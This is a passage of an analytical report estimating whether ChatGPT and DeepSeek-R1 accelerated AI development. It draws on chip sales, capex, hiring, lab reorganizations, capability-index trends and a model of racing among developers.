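| October 29, 2023 | More than 16.1 | — | 14.5 |
| January 28, 2024 | 16.1 | 5.0 | 18.4 |

Nvidia's data center revenue grew only 14% from a year earlier in the quarter to April 2023, which ended five months after ChatGPT's release, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*. But in the same document, Nvidia predicted total revenue of $11 billion for the next quarter, up from $7.19 billion. Since chips take months to make, many of those it expected to sell by July must have been in production already. Nvidia had either ordered more chips in early 2023 or planned a large supply of H100s before ChatGPT, and had probably done some of both.

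Over the next three months, the commitments rose by 53%. *Q2FY24 CFO Commentary* attributes most of the increase to long-term supply needs for data center products. The increase is therefore much more useful evidence than the total, since Nvidia also buys parts for gaming chips. In May, chief executive Jensen Huang had said that companies were racing to put generative AI into every product and that Nvidia was "significantly increasing our supply to meet surging demand" (NVIDIA, 2023). He had an obvious interest in telling investors that, but Nvidia backed the claim with billions of dollars in commitments.

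Some of Nvidia's agreements with manufacturers let it cancel, reschedule or adjust its orders, according to its quarterly filing, reproduced by CapEdge. A supplier worried about a shortage might therefore order more than it expects to need.

A chipmaker's commitments to buy parts can also fall while production is rising. By January 2024, Nvidia's commitments had fallen from the previous quarter because some components were arriving sooner, according to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*. A company that buys $4 billion of parts a quarter and has to order four quarters ahead has $16 billion in commitments. If the wait then shortens to three quarters and the company buys $5 billion a quarter, its commitments fall to $15 billion even though it is making 25% more. Nvidia's data center revenue grew by 27% in the quarter when its commitments fell, so it would have been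 a mistake to conclude that the rush was over.

Among customers, the best early signal is the value of leases signed but not yet started. If a cloud company signs a lease in March for a building due in two years, it discloses the commitment long before the building adds any capacity. As with capex guidance, the useful figure is the change from one quarter to the next, after subtracting canceled leases. Microsoft gave up some leases in late 2024, so a total that counted only new ones would have exaggerated how fast it was expanding.

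### Chip sales after DeepSeek-R1

Chip sales show no comparable surge after R1. The table adds up Epoch's estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The last column gives sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to sell in China under American export rules.

| Quarter | New capacity, millions of H100-equivalents | Change from previous quarter | H20s sold |
|---|---|---|---|
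| Q2 2024 | 1.12 | +21% | 224,000 |
| Q3 2024 | 1.36 | +22% | 274,000 |
| Q4 2024 | 1.90 | +40% | 325,000 |
| Q1 2025 | 2.72 | +43% | 362,000 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.05 | +12% | 153,000 |
| Q3 2025 | 3.89 | +28% | 17,000 |

New capacity rose by 43% in the quarter when R1 came out, but this may not have been a reaction to R1. Growth had already sped up the quarter before, when Nvidia began selling the B200, which Epoch counts as two and a half H100s, and few new orders could have arrived by the end of March. Almost a third of the increase comes from Amazon and Huawei, for which Epoch has little quarterly information. Epoch assumes their sales were the same in every quarter of 2024 and higher from January 2025, so part of the jump at the new year comes from the method.

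A reaction to R1 could have started to appear by the second and third quarters of 2025, but growth was slower then than in the previous two quarters. Excluding the H20, Nvidia sold about 880,000 chips in the last quarter of 2024, 850,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and 880,000 in the second. Sales first exceeded a million in the third quarter. Nearly all the growth in Nvidia's capacity in the first half of 2025 came from more powerful chips, which it had designed long before R1.

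The number of chips may understate how much production grew, because each B200 combines two large processors and so needs more silicon and packaging than an H100. If packaging limited production, orders could have surged while sales stayed steady. R1 may therefore have made buyers try to get more chips, even though the sales figures rule out a large, quick increase in total supply.

### Chinese demand for the H20

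Chinese cloud companies had the most direct reason to order more chips after R1. Their customers wanted to use the model, and the H20 was the main AI chip that Nvidia could legally sell to these companies. H20 sales rose by 11% in the first quarter of 2025, after rising by 23% and 19% in the two quarters before, so on these figures R1 didn't make sales grow faster.

Sales are a poor measure of Chinese orders in this case, though. A customer that ordered in February might have expected delivery in the summer, but in April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to export the H20. Sales then collapsed, so many of the chips that Chinese companies ordered after R1 may never have arrived. Epoch's estimate for the first quarter also has a 90% range of about 298,000 to 440,000 chips, which is wide enough that there could have been a substantial increase.

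Even records of the orders would be hard to interpret. Chinese buyers had good reason to fear that Washington would ban the H20, and stocking up before a ban would raise orders in the same way as demand for chips to run R1. An analyst could try to distinguish the two motives by checking whether the companies used the chips immediately or stored them.

Official sales figures also miss part of Chinese demand. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. It considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. DIGITIMES estimates that Chinese customers account for 15 to 25% of Nvidia's data center business, counting smuggling, Chinese data centers abroad and rented machines, compared with 2.2% in Nvidia's official accounts. After R1, a Chinese company that needed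 computing power quickly could have rented it abroad without buying any H20s.

Epoch counts each H20 as about 15% of an H100, so the 362,000 sold in the first quarter of 2025 made up only 2% of worldwide computing capacity. That share understates their value for running R1, because the H20 has plenty of fast memory, which helps more with answering users than with training.

### Stargate and OpenAI's capacity

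Builders broke ground at Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, seven months before R1's release, so R1 can't explain why construction began. Stargate is the easiest construction project to mistake for a response to R1 because it was announced one day after the release. R1 may have helped OpenAI and its partners argue for later sites, or made them hurry at Abilene.

OpenAI has published its total computing capacity as electrical power, which allows a direct comparison. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* converts the figures into H100-equivalents.

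| End of year | Power | Epoch's estimate in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.7 million |

OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2024, before R1. If it had tripled again in 2025, it would have reached 1.8 gigawatts by the end of the year, and it actually reached 1.9. By this comparison, R1 made almost no difference to the growth in OpenAI's capacity.

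However, rounding makes the comparison much less precise than it looks. A figure of 0.2 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and 0.6 could mean 0.55 to 0.65. OpenAI's capacity could therefore have grown by a factor of 2.2 to 4.3 in 2024, and the same growth in 2025 would give between 1.2 and 2.8 gigawatts. R1 could have added or removed hundreds of megawatts without visibly breaking the trend. Given the usual construction times, most of the power that OpenAI gained in 2025 probably came from sites planned before R1.

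OpenAI also received a larger share of the world's new chips. Epoch AI estimates that new computing power worldwide was 2.7 times as large in 2025 as in 2024. By the figures in the table, OpenAI added about 283,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 1.3 million in 2025, or 4.6 times as many. Its share of new capacity therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7, from roughly 5% to 9%. (This is a rough calculation, since some chips sold late in one year start work in the next.)

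If OpenAI's share had stayed the same, it would have added about 760,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 instead of 1.3 million. The additional chips let OpenAI train and run larger models, but when supply is short, most of them would otherwise have gone to someone else. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply almost two years after R1. OpenAI may have wanted the chips partly because it feared DeepSeek, but it also had a fast-growing number of paying customers to serve.

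## Hiring and reorganization of research

A company can reassign its researchers and computers within a week, but new chips take months to arrive and new staff often take as long to recruit. A quick response to a rival should therefore show first in how the company uses the people and machines it already has.

Suppose a developer is training its next model on 20,000 chips and expects to finish in 90 days. A rival releases something better on the day training starts, and the developer lends the project another 10,000 chips from other research:

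training time = computing needed ÷ chips = (20,000 × 90) ÷ 30,000 = 60 days

The model is ready a month early if the work divides perfectly among the extra chips. The other research gets all its computing time back during the month saved, but its results arrive later. The company has bought nothing and hired nobody, and its published accounts look the same.

Companies publish their total number of employees but seldom say how many work on each model or how they divide their computing power, so outsiders depend mostly on leaks. At the start of February 2023, days before it announced Bard, Google wouldn't confirm that it was working on a public chatbot, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023).

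### Google's reassignments after ChatGPT

Grant and Metz reported that some of the staff Google reassigned during its "code red" in December 2022 worked on tools for making images. The effort therefore went beyond matching ChatGPT. By January 2023, Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features, according to a New York Times article in Deccan Herald.

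An internal memo seen by CNBC gives the clearest evidence that a rival's release changed research priorities. It told the team behind the LaMDA chatbot to prioritize a response "as a result of ChatGPT" and added that "in the short term, it takes precedence over other projects." Few public documents name the rival, the team and the change in priorities together. But this team already worked on chatbots, so the memo may have changed the team's deadline more than the kind of work it did.

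Pichai told investors in Alphabet's *2022 Q4 Earnings Call* (2023) that the company had been preparing for this moment "since early last year", many months before ChatGPT. He was probably right about the research, since Google had the models, but the memo suggests that it had no product ready to launch on that schedule. A roadmap from the autumn of 2022 would show how much of the product work was new, but Google hasn't published one.

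Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that workers said Google was making compromises on misinformation and other harms to catch up.

### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

On April 20, 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, Google combined its two main AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and let it run largely on its own from London. DeepMind was best known for programs that play Go and predict the shapes of proteins, while the Brain team, part of Google Research, worked more closely with Google's products. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI."

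DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, took charge of the new unit, Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist and stopped managing large teams. In his note to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023), Hassabis wrote that they needed to work faster and make decisions more simply.

The merger made permanent a partnership that Brain and DeepMind had already begun. On February 2, Alphabet said it would stop reporting DeepMind's costs among its experimental businesses, because DeepMind had worked more and more with the rest of the company "over the past few years". In March, The Information reported that Brain and DeepMind were jointly developing a model called Gemini, according to The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is going all in*. But both steps became public after ChatGPT came out, so they may have been part of the reaction to it.

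That July, in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, Patel (2023) asked Hassabis whether Google had merged the laboratories because of ChatGPT. Hassabis called the link "more indirect". He said the public's enthusiasm had confirmed that AI was ready for use outside the laboratory, and that Google's leaders then discussed what this would require, including more computing power in one place. By his account, ChatGPT influenced the merger by revealing demand. His explanation is plausible, although he had just taken over the unit and had reason to play down any panic. ChatGPT probably explains why Google merged the laboratories that spring rather than later, but their growing cooperation had already put a merger in prospect.

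A merger can speed up development without adding researchers. If two laboratories each train a large language model on 10,000 chips, together they can train one model with twice the computing power in the same time. Google gets this gain only once from merging two laboratories, and the merger may also reduce research with no immediate product, which had been DeepMind's specialty.

It is hard to tell from outside how the Google DeepMind merger affected the speed of research. Hassabis credited the merger's pooled talent and computing power with a faster pace, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026), but he was judging his own work. An earlier report, The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger*, describes continuing tensions and complaints from Hassabis about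 staff leaving for OpenAI. Both accounts could be accurate, since a merger may slow people down for a year while they settle who decides what, and help them afterward.

### Limits on publishing research

In February 2023, Dean told his staff to hold off on sharing their work outside Google. He had previously encouraged them to publish freely, and they had produced nearly 500 studies since 2019, according to the Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Under the new policy, researchers could publish only after Google had a chance to use their findings in its products. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* attributes the change partly to concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

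This reaction to a rival could slow the field. Google may turn its discoveries into products sooner, but other laboratories have to wait for Google to share those discoveries or make them independently. OpenAI was becoming more secretive too. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety.

Counting papers is a poor way to measure the change. At about ten studies a month, a 20% cut would mean two fewer, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. Papers written before the order would also keep appearing for months. And a count gives a minor study the same weight as the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. How long Google holds back its important results would be a more useful measure, but outsiders usually learn when Google made a discovery only if it eventually publishes the work.

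### Layoffs in the same months

While Google was moving people onto AI, it was also cutting jobs.

| Company | Announced | Jobs cut |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | November 2022 | About 11,000 |
| Microsoft | January 2023 | 10,000 |
| Alphabet | January 2023 | About 12,000 |
| Meta, second round | March 2023 | About 10,000 |

Meta announced its first cuts three weeks before ChatGPT came out, so they can't have been a response to it. The companies had hired heavily during the pandemic (Alphabet added nearly 34,000 people in 2022 alone) and were worried about a slowing economy. These causes would have led to layoffs that winter even without ChatGPT.

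The layoffs don't show that the companies were neglecting AI. Alphabet told investors that it would hire more slowly in 2023 but keep recruiting in priority areas, especially engineers. Microsoft confirmed its new investment in OpenAI five days after announcing its cuts. Total headcount can fall while AI teams grow, just as Meta's total capital expenditure fell in 2023 while its AI spending rose. The layoffs may have helped executives move resources to AI, because they were already reviewing every team's budget.

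### Job advertisements and headcount

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report, tracks the share of US job advertisements that ask for at least one AI skill, using data from the company Lightcast. The 2023 edition put the share at 1.7% in 2021 and 1.9% in 2022. The 2024 edition revised the 2022 figure to 2.0% and reported a fall to 1.6% in 2023. By this measure, demand for AI skills was rising before ChatGPT's release and fell in the year after it. The 2024 edition attributes the fall partly to fewer advertisements from leading AI companies.

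That doesn't mean ChatGPT reduced hiring for frontier research. Most of these advertisements come from ordinary employers, such as banks hiring people to detect fraud, and leading researchers are more likely to be recruited directly than to answer an advertisement. Yearly figures are also too coarse to isolate any reaction to R1, because the 2025 share would include the effects of eleven months of other news.

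Headcount is available every quarter. The table gives the number of employees in Alphabet's quarterly results, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| End of | Employees | Average change per quarter since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 156,500 | |
| December 2022 | 190,200 | +8,400 |
| March 2023 | 190,700 | +500 |
| June 2023 | 181,800 | −8,900 |
| December 2023 | 182,500 | +400 |
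| June 2024 | 179,600 | −1,500 |
| September 2024 | 181,300 | +1,700 |
| December 2024 | 183,300 | +2,100 |
| March 2025 | 185,700 | +2,400 |
| June 2025 | 187,100 | +1,400 |

Headcount can lag months behind a decision to cut staff. Alphabet announced layoffs in January 2023, but its March total still included almost everyone affected, according to its *An update on certain reporting and disclosure topics* (2023). Someone who looked only at that total would have thought the company was still growing.

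Alphabet added 2,400 people in the first quarter of 2025, when R1 came out, three times as many as in the whole of 2024. This is weak evidence of a reaction to R1, because hiring had already picked up in the summer of 2024 and had risen by a few hundred a quarter since. It then slowed in the spring, when people hired in response to R1 would have started work. The totals also include everyone from advertising salespeople to phone designers. If Alphabet had hired 200 more AI researchers because of R1, they would be about 0.1% of its staff and impossible to detect in the totals.

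### Meta's war rooms

Meta's response to DeepSeek is the best-documented example of quick reorganization after R1, though the account comes from anonymous sources. By January 27, a week after the release, Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done so well for so little money. The Information broke the story, and *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) summarized it that day. Two of the teams studied how to copy DeepSeek's cheap methods for training and running models, The Decoder reported. Another looked into its training data, and the last considered redesigning Meta's own models.

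The four teams were created to study DeepSeek, so the cause of the reallocation is clear, but its size is unclear. The teams could have had 20 engineers or 200 in total, and they may have returned to their old projects within weeks. Their work could still have mattered a great deal, because DeepSeek had published its methods and a small group that understood them could make thousands of chips more productive.

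Unlike some others at Meta, Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, did not sound alarmed by DeepSeek's success. He saw it as a victory for open models over proprietary ones, according to Windows Central. That view suited Meta, which gave its own models away.

### R1 or Llama 4?

Meta reorganized on a much larger scale that summer. In June 2025, it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On June 30, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang, and listed new researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

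Meta announced the laboratory 161 days after the release of R1 and 86 days after it released Llama 4 on April 5. Many developers found Llama 4 weaker than Meta's test results had led them to expect, and Meta had entered a specially tuned version in a popular public ranking of chatbots. Meta also delayed the largest model in the family.

Llama 4's failure explains the new laboratory better than R1's release does. If R1 alone had convinced Zuckerberg that he needed different people, Meta could have started recruiting in February. Instead, he let the existing team finish Llama 4 and replaced the leadership after the model failed. Engineers could study R1's cheaper training method in a war room, but Meta probably would not have paid so much for new leaders unless it had lost confidence in the old ones.

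R1 may still have contributed, because people judged Llama 4 against the other models they could use. Meta's executives were already worried in January that the next Llama wouldn't match DeepSeek. Without R1, the same Llama 4 might have been the best open model available, and Meta might have kept its team. If Llama 4 had been excellent, R1 would probably have led to little more than the war rooms. R1 and Llama 4's weakness worked together, so it makes no sense to give each a percentage. Messages showing when Zuckerberg first approached Wang and the other recruits would help clarify R1's role, particularly if he did so before April.

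### New researchers and moved researchers

Most of the researchers Meta announced that June already worked on frontier AI elsewhere. If a laboratory of 500 hires 50 people from another laboratory of the same size, it grows by 10%, its rival shrinks by 10%, and the field has as many researchers as before. To find out how much hiring adds to the whole field, one has to subtract these moves:

growth of the field = all hires − hires from other frontier laboratories − people leaving the field

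Suppose the laboratories hire 100 researchers in a year, 60 from each other and 40 from outside AI research, while 10 other researchers leave the field. The laboratories can truthfully announce 100 new researchers, but the field has grown by only 30.

Research can speed up when people change employers. Someone who spent half the week waiting for computers may get twice as much done at a company with plenty of them, and researchers also bring know-how that their old employer never published. But the old team has to replace them, and newcomers need time to learn how things work, so the first effect on the field may be a small delay. A bonus that persuades someone to stay increases spending without adding any research.

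High pay should eventually attract more people to AI research. Physicists and software engineers can switch to AI within months, but a student who started a doctorate in 2025 because of Meta's offers would probably finish around 2030. In the first year after a breakthrough, companies that want experienced researchers mostly have to hire them from each other.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each hired one of Google's leading AI researchers, and in August Dean left with three other prominent engineers to found a startup, Discovery Loop, according to The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*. Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind the same day. Google had missed a planned June launch of its flagship model, and *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) presents the changes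 as a response to delays and departures. Alphabet didn't explain the timing. A count of reorganizations as evidence of acceleration would include this one, even though it followed a model delay.

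## Capability trends and estimates of time gained

More money, chips and staff don't guarantee that better AI arrives sooner. An analyst can check whether the pace of progress changed after a rival's breakthrough, or estimate how much time the extra investment prompted by the breakthrough could have saved.

### The largest training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. This single rate can't show whether growth changed after ChatGPT's release.

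The largest training runs don't seem to have grown faster after ChatGPT's release, based on a rough comparison of estimates in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. ChatGPT can't have affected the earlier rate, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 before releasing ChatGPT.

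Uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute is enough to hide a large change in growth in either direction. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Annual growth would have risen from 3.2-fold to 5.9-fold at the low end of that interval, and fallen from 5.9-fold to 2.9-fold at the high end.

The surge in chip sales in 2023 also didn't necessarily make the largest training runs bigger. Developers needed many chips to serve ChatGPT's users, and several companies were training models of similar size at the same time.

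### A break in April 2024

Training compute is still an input, so Epoch also looked for a change in its capabilities index. It took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. It then fitted a line that can bend once:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ) + e

Here t is time in years, τ is the date of the bend, b is the yearly gain before it, b + c is the yearly gain after it, and e is the part the line doesn't explain. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for τ, found the best line for each, and chose the date with the smallest total squared error.

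The bend fit best at April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterward, almost twice as fast. Because a line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, Epoch used two standard scores that penalize extra parameters. Both favored the bend, by factors of about 14 and 6. This is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence that progress sped up.

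The date is much less certain. When Epoch refitted the line to repeated random samples of its models, the middle 90% of the dates ran from March 17, 2023, to August 19, 2024, and the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times. ChatGPT and R1 both came out outside that date range, ChatGPT 16 months before the best-fitting date and R1 more than nine months after it.

This timing is close to decisive for R1, because a release in January 2025 can't have caused progress to speed up in 2024. It is less conclusive for ChatGPT, because any response would have taken time to produce better models. The data are also sparse around ChatGPT's release, the period that matters most. Only four of the 17 records came before the release, and only one, GPT-4, came in the 15 months after it.

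One of the 17 points may also have the wrong date. The table used for the fit gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a date in May 2024. Epoch AI has since listed the May and September versions separately, with scores of 127.2 and 132.7. If the old table combined the later score with the earlier date, correcting it would probably move the bend later.

Any acceleration may have been gradual rather than a sharp bend in the trend. Epoch AI didn't compare its line with a smooth curve, and its paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous. A gradual acceleration would have no particular date to match with a rival's breakthrough.

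*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where a 15-point gain doesn't mean the same thing at every level. If ten points near the top of the index represent less real improvement than ten points lower down, some of the measured acceleration comes from the scale.

### Delayed investment or reasoning models

Faster progress in 2024 has two main explanations. ChatGPT may have set off a rise in investment that took over a year to produce better models, or developers may have found a better way to train models.

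The timing of the investment explanation is plausible. Sales of AI computing power surged from the spring of 2023. Installation and training take time, so the first results should have appeared in early or mid-2024.

The case for better training rests on reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted later results. On three measures, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch cautions that several changes happened at around the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer.

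The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The other three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works best. A speed-up caused by a general increase in computing power would probably have appeared in WeirdML too. But Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML results that predate reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

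The main objection to crediting reasoning models with the speedup in progress is that it may have begun before they existed. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the start of faster growth in METR's time horizons (the length of the tasks that models can complete) to February or March 2024, months before o1-preview. It also notes that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend.

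On Epoch's index, the top score among models without built-in reasoning rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4's release, from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus. It then rose by 11 points in the year to February 2025, and was already rising at about that rate before o1-preview came out.

That looks like the delayed result of investment, but GPT-4's long lead exaggerates the change, because other developers' progress didn't raise the record until they passed GPT-4. Models without built-in reasoning gained about 6 points a year over the two years after GPT-4, compared with a rise of about 7 points in the record in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So the investment boom alone didn't make these models improve faster than models had before ChatGPT, though developers had probably moved their best people and many of their chips to reasoning models by late 2024.

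Reasoning models therefore explain the acceleration better than investment does, though investment may still have helped, since reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing power. But the first reasoning models came from OpenAI, which had also made ChatGPT, so fear of ChatGPT can't explain why they were built. The money ChatGPT brought in may have helped pay for them.

### Progress after DeepSeek-R1

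If R1 had sped up the leading developers, the record score should have risen faster in 2025. The table uses Epoch's scores. Its first row comes from an older edition of the index, so GPT-4 has two slightly different scores.

| Year ending January 20 | Record at the start | Record at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 118.6 (GPT-3.5) | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 7.2 |
| 2025 | 126.2 (GPT-4) | 142.7 (o1) | 16.5 |
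| 2026 | 142.7 (o1) | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 12.4 |

The record score rose more slowly in the year after R1 than in the year before, but the earlier year included the one-off jump from the first reasoning models. According to Epoch's latest analysis, the record has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. It rose at the same rate from January to early August 2026. The time between record-setting models also did not clearly change after R1.

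The trend for reasoning models before R1 is very short, because OpenAI had released the first of them only four months earlier. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.2 Pro extends about two points either way, or about eight weeks of progress at 14 points a year. R1 could have brought models forward by a month without visibly changing the index.

METR's time horizons can't establish whether rival breakthroughs accelerated AI development. Epoch finds that the horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024, while the LessWrong post puts the change about seven months earlier. The recent estimates are also very uncertain, with an interval for Claude Opus 4.5 that runs from under two hours to over 20 hours. According to Globaia, METR considers estimates above 16 hours less reliable. The newest models have reached that level.

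### Weeks or months: the dispute over ChatGPT

The effects people have argued about are too small for the index to detect. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, commenters argued in unusual detail on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Christiano had worked on it from 2017 to 2020 to make AI safer, but critics thought it had mostly helped companies build better products.

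Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that the effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Paul Christiano first called this unreasonable. Habryka then guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, and Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion, or 2–5%, to a total that large.

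He estimated that raising total investment by that much could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, by one to two weeks. If the increase lasted only a year, he expected a speedup of less than a week. Including ChatGPT's other effects, he put the total at one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated the time gained at 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly to AGI than most AI investment, so he gave each dollar three to five times the weight. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. He raised his figure for ChatGPT's impact by half after the bank UBS estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in January.

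Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about what would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano thought people had underestimated language models, and that some other product would soon have corrected this. He expected that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked about as well as RLHF. Habryka pointed out that hardly any other company had set up RLHF. He later cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which he believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF, as evidence that the simpler method didn't produce a usable product. If Habryka was right, competitors would have needed longer to release something similar, and ChatGPT's effect was larger than Christiano thought.

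### From extra investment to time gained

Christiano didn't show how he got from 2–5% more investment to one or two weeks, but a simple calculation gives a similar answer. If computing power is growing at a steady rate, having more of it is like being further along the same path:

time gained = ln(actual ÷ without ChatGPT) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

If computing power grows fivefold a year, having 5% more of it puts a developer ln(1.05) ÷ ln(5) = 0.03 years ahead, or 11 days, and having 2% more puts it four to five days ahead. Slower growth makes the lead much longer. At 72% a year, the rate at which the largest companies' capex has grown, the same 2–5% puts a developer two to five weeks ahead.

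Spending figures published since then make it possible to redo the estimate. The table uses fivefold growth throughout.

| Assumed effect of ChatGPT | Extra spending | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of the $200–500 billion guessed in 2023 | 2–5% | 4 to 11 days |
| $10 billion of the four largest companies' 2023 capex ($154 billion) | 7% | 15 days |
| $10 billion of Nvidia's data center revenue in the year to January 2024 ($47.5 billion) | 27% | 54 days |
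| Capex from 2023 to 2025, if it would otherwise have kept growing by 28% a year | 1% | 3 days |
| Capex from 2023 to 2025, if it would otherwise have stayed at its 2022 level | 70% | 120 days |

Habryka's guess for total investment was probably too high for this purpose, since it exceeds the four largest companies' entire capex. Nvidia's revenue is closer to what the industry spent on AI computing, and his $10 billion works out to almost eight weeks against that smaller total. Christiano's estimate may therefore be too low, even if he was right about how investment turns into time.

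The last two rows use the same spending figures, but the estimates of time gained range from three days to four months, depending on the counterfactual. The four-month estimate could be too low, because the formula assumes that computing power would have grown just as fast without ChatGPT. If growth had also been slower, developers would have needed longer to make up the difference.

Other adjustments lower the estimate. Much of the extra computing power went to answering customers and running other products, which doesn't directly improve the next model. Progress also depends on better methods, and doubling the number of chips doesn't double the rate of new ideas. If half of progress comes from computing power and the rest would have happened anyway, the estimate falls from 54 days to 27.

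GPT-4 also limits how much ChatGPT could have sped up AI development. OpenAI released it 104 days after ChatGPT, and it would have been just as capable without the earlier launch. If it would have caused the same excitement, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most 104 days, or about 15 weeks. Capabilities would have moved forward by less than that, since OpenAI and Google already had the money to work at nearly full speed during those months. On this view, the top of Habryka's range is too high, and the bottom is possible only if the early excitement mattered a great deal.

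But GPT-4 might not have had the same effect by itself. Another commenter on Christiano's post thought ChatGPT caused so much excitement mainly because it was free and easy to use. If OpenAI had sold GPT-4 only to software developers, the boom might not have started until a later chatbot came out. OpenAI and its competitors had strong reasons to build a chatbot eventually, so a delay of several months is more plausible than one of several years.

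A gain of a few weeks seems most likely, and several months is possible. All of these estimates include only the effect of earlier investment. ChatGPT also brought AI to lawmakers' attention sooner, and any regulation that slows development would offset part of the gain.

### Competition in general

Some estimates of racing's effect are much larger because they compare competing companies with companies that agree on a pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI developers during a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. A developer that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys the value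 of all of them.

In the model, going slower gives safety research more time. A developer accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the accumulated danger by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each developer considers only its own share of the danger it adds. κ measures how much a head start helps. Being a year ahead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Under a common rule, no developer gets ahead and they all consider the full danger, so they accept a delay that lowers the danger by only 0.25%.

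Competing developers use half of their computing power for research and finish in 18 months, while under a common rule they use 0.06% and take 69 months.

These numbers describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He chose κ so that the competing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The model shows how strong competition would have to be to produce that behavior, but it is not evidence that competition is that strong.

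The table shows how the two times change with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Competing, months | Common rule, months |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 | 69 |
| 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed | 18 | About 48 (calculated from Gan's formula) |
| Slower technology, κ chosen again | 36 | 84 |
| Faster technology, same κ | 7 | 63 |
| Two developers | 27.7 | 69 |
| Four or five developers | 14.6 | 69 |
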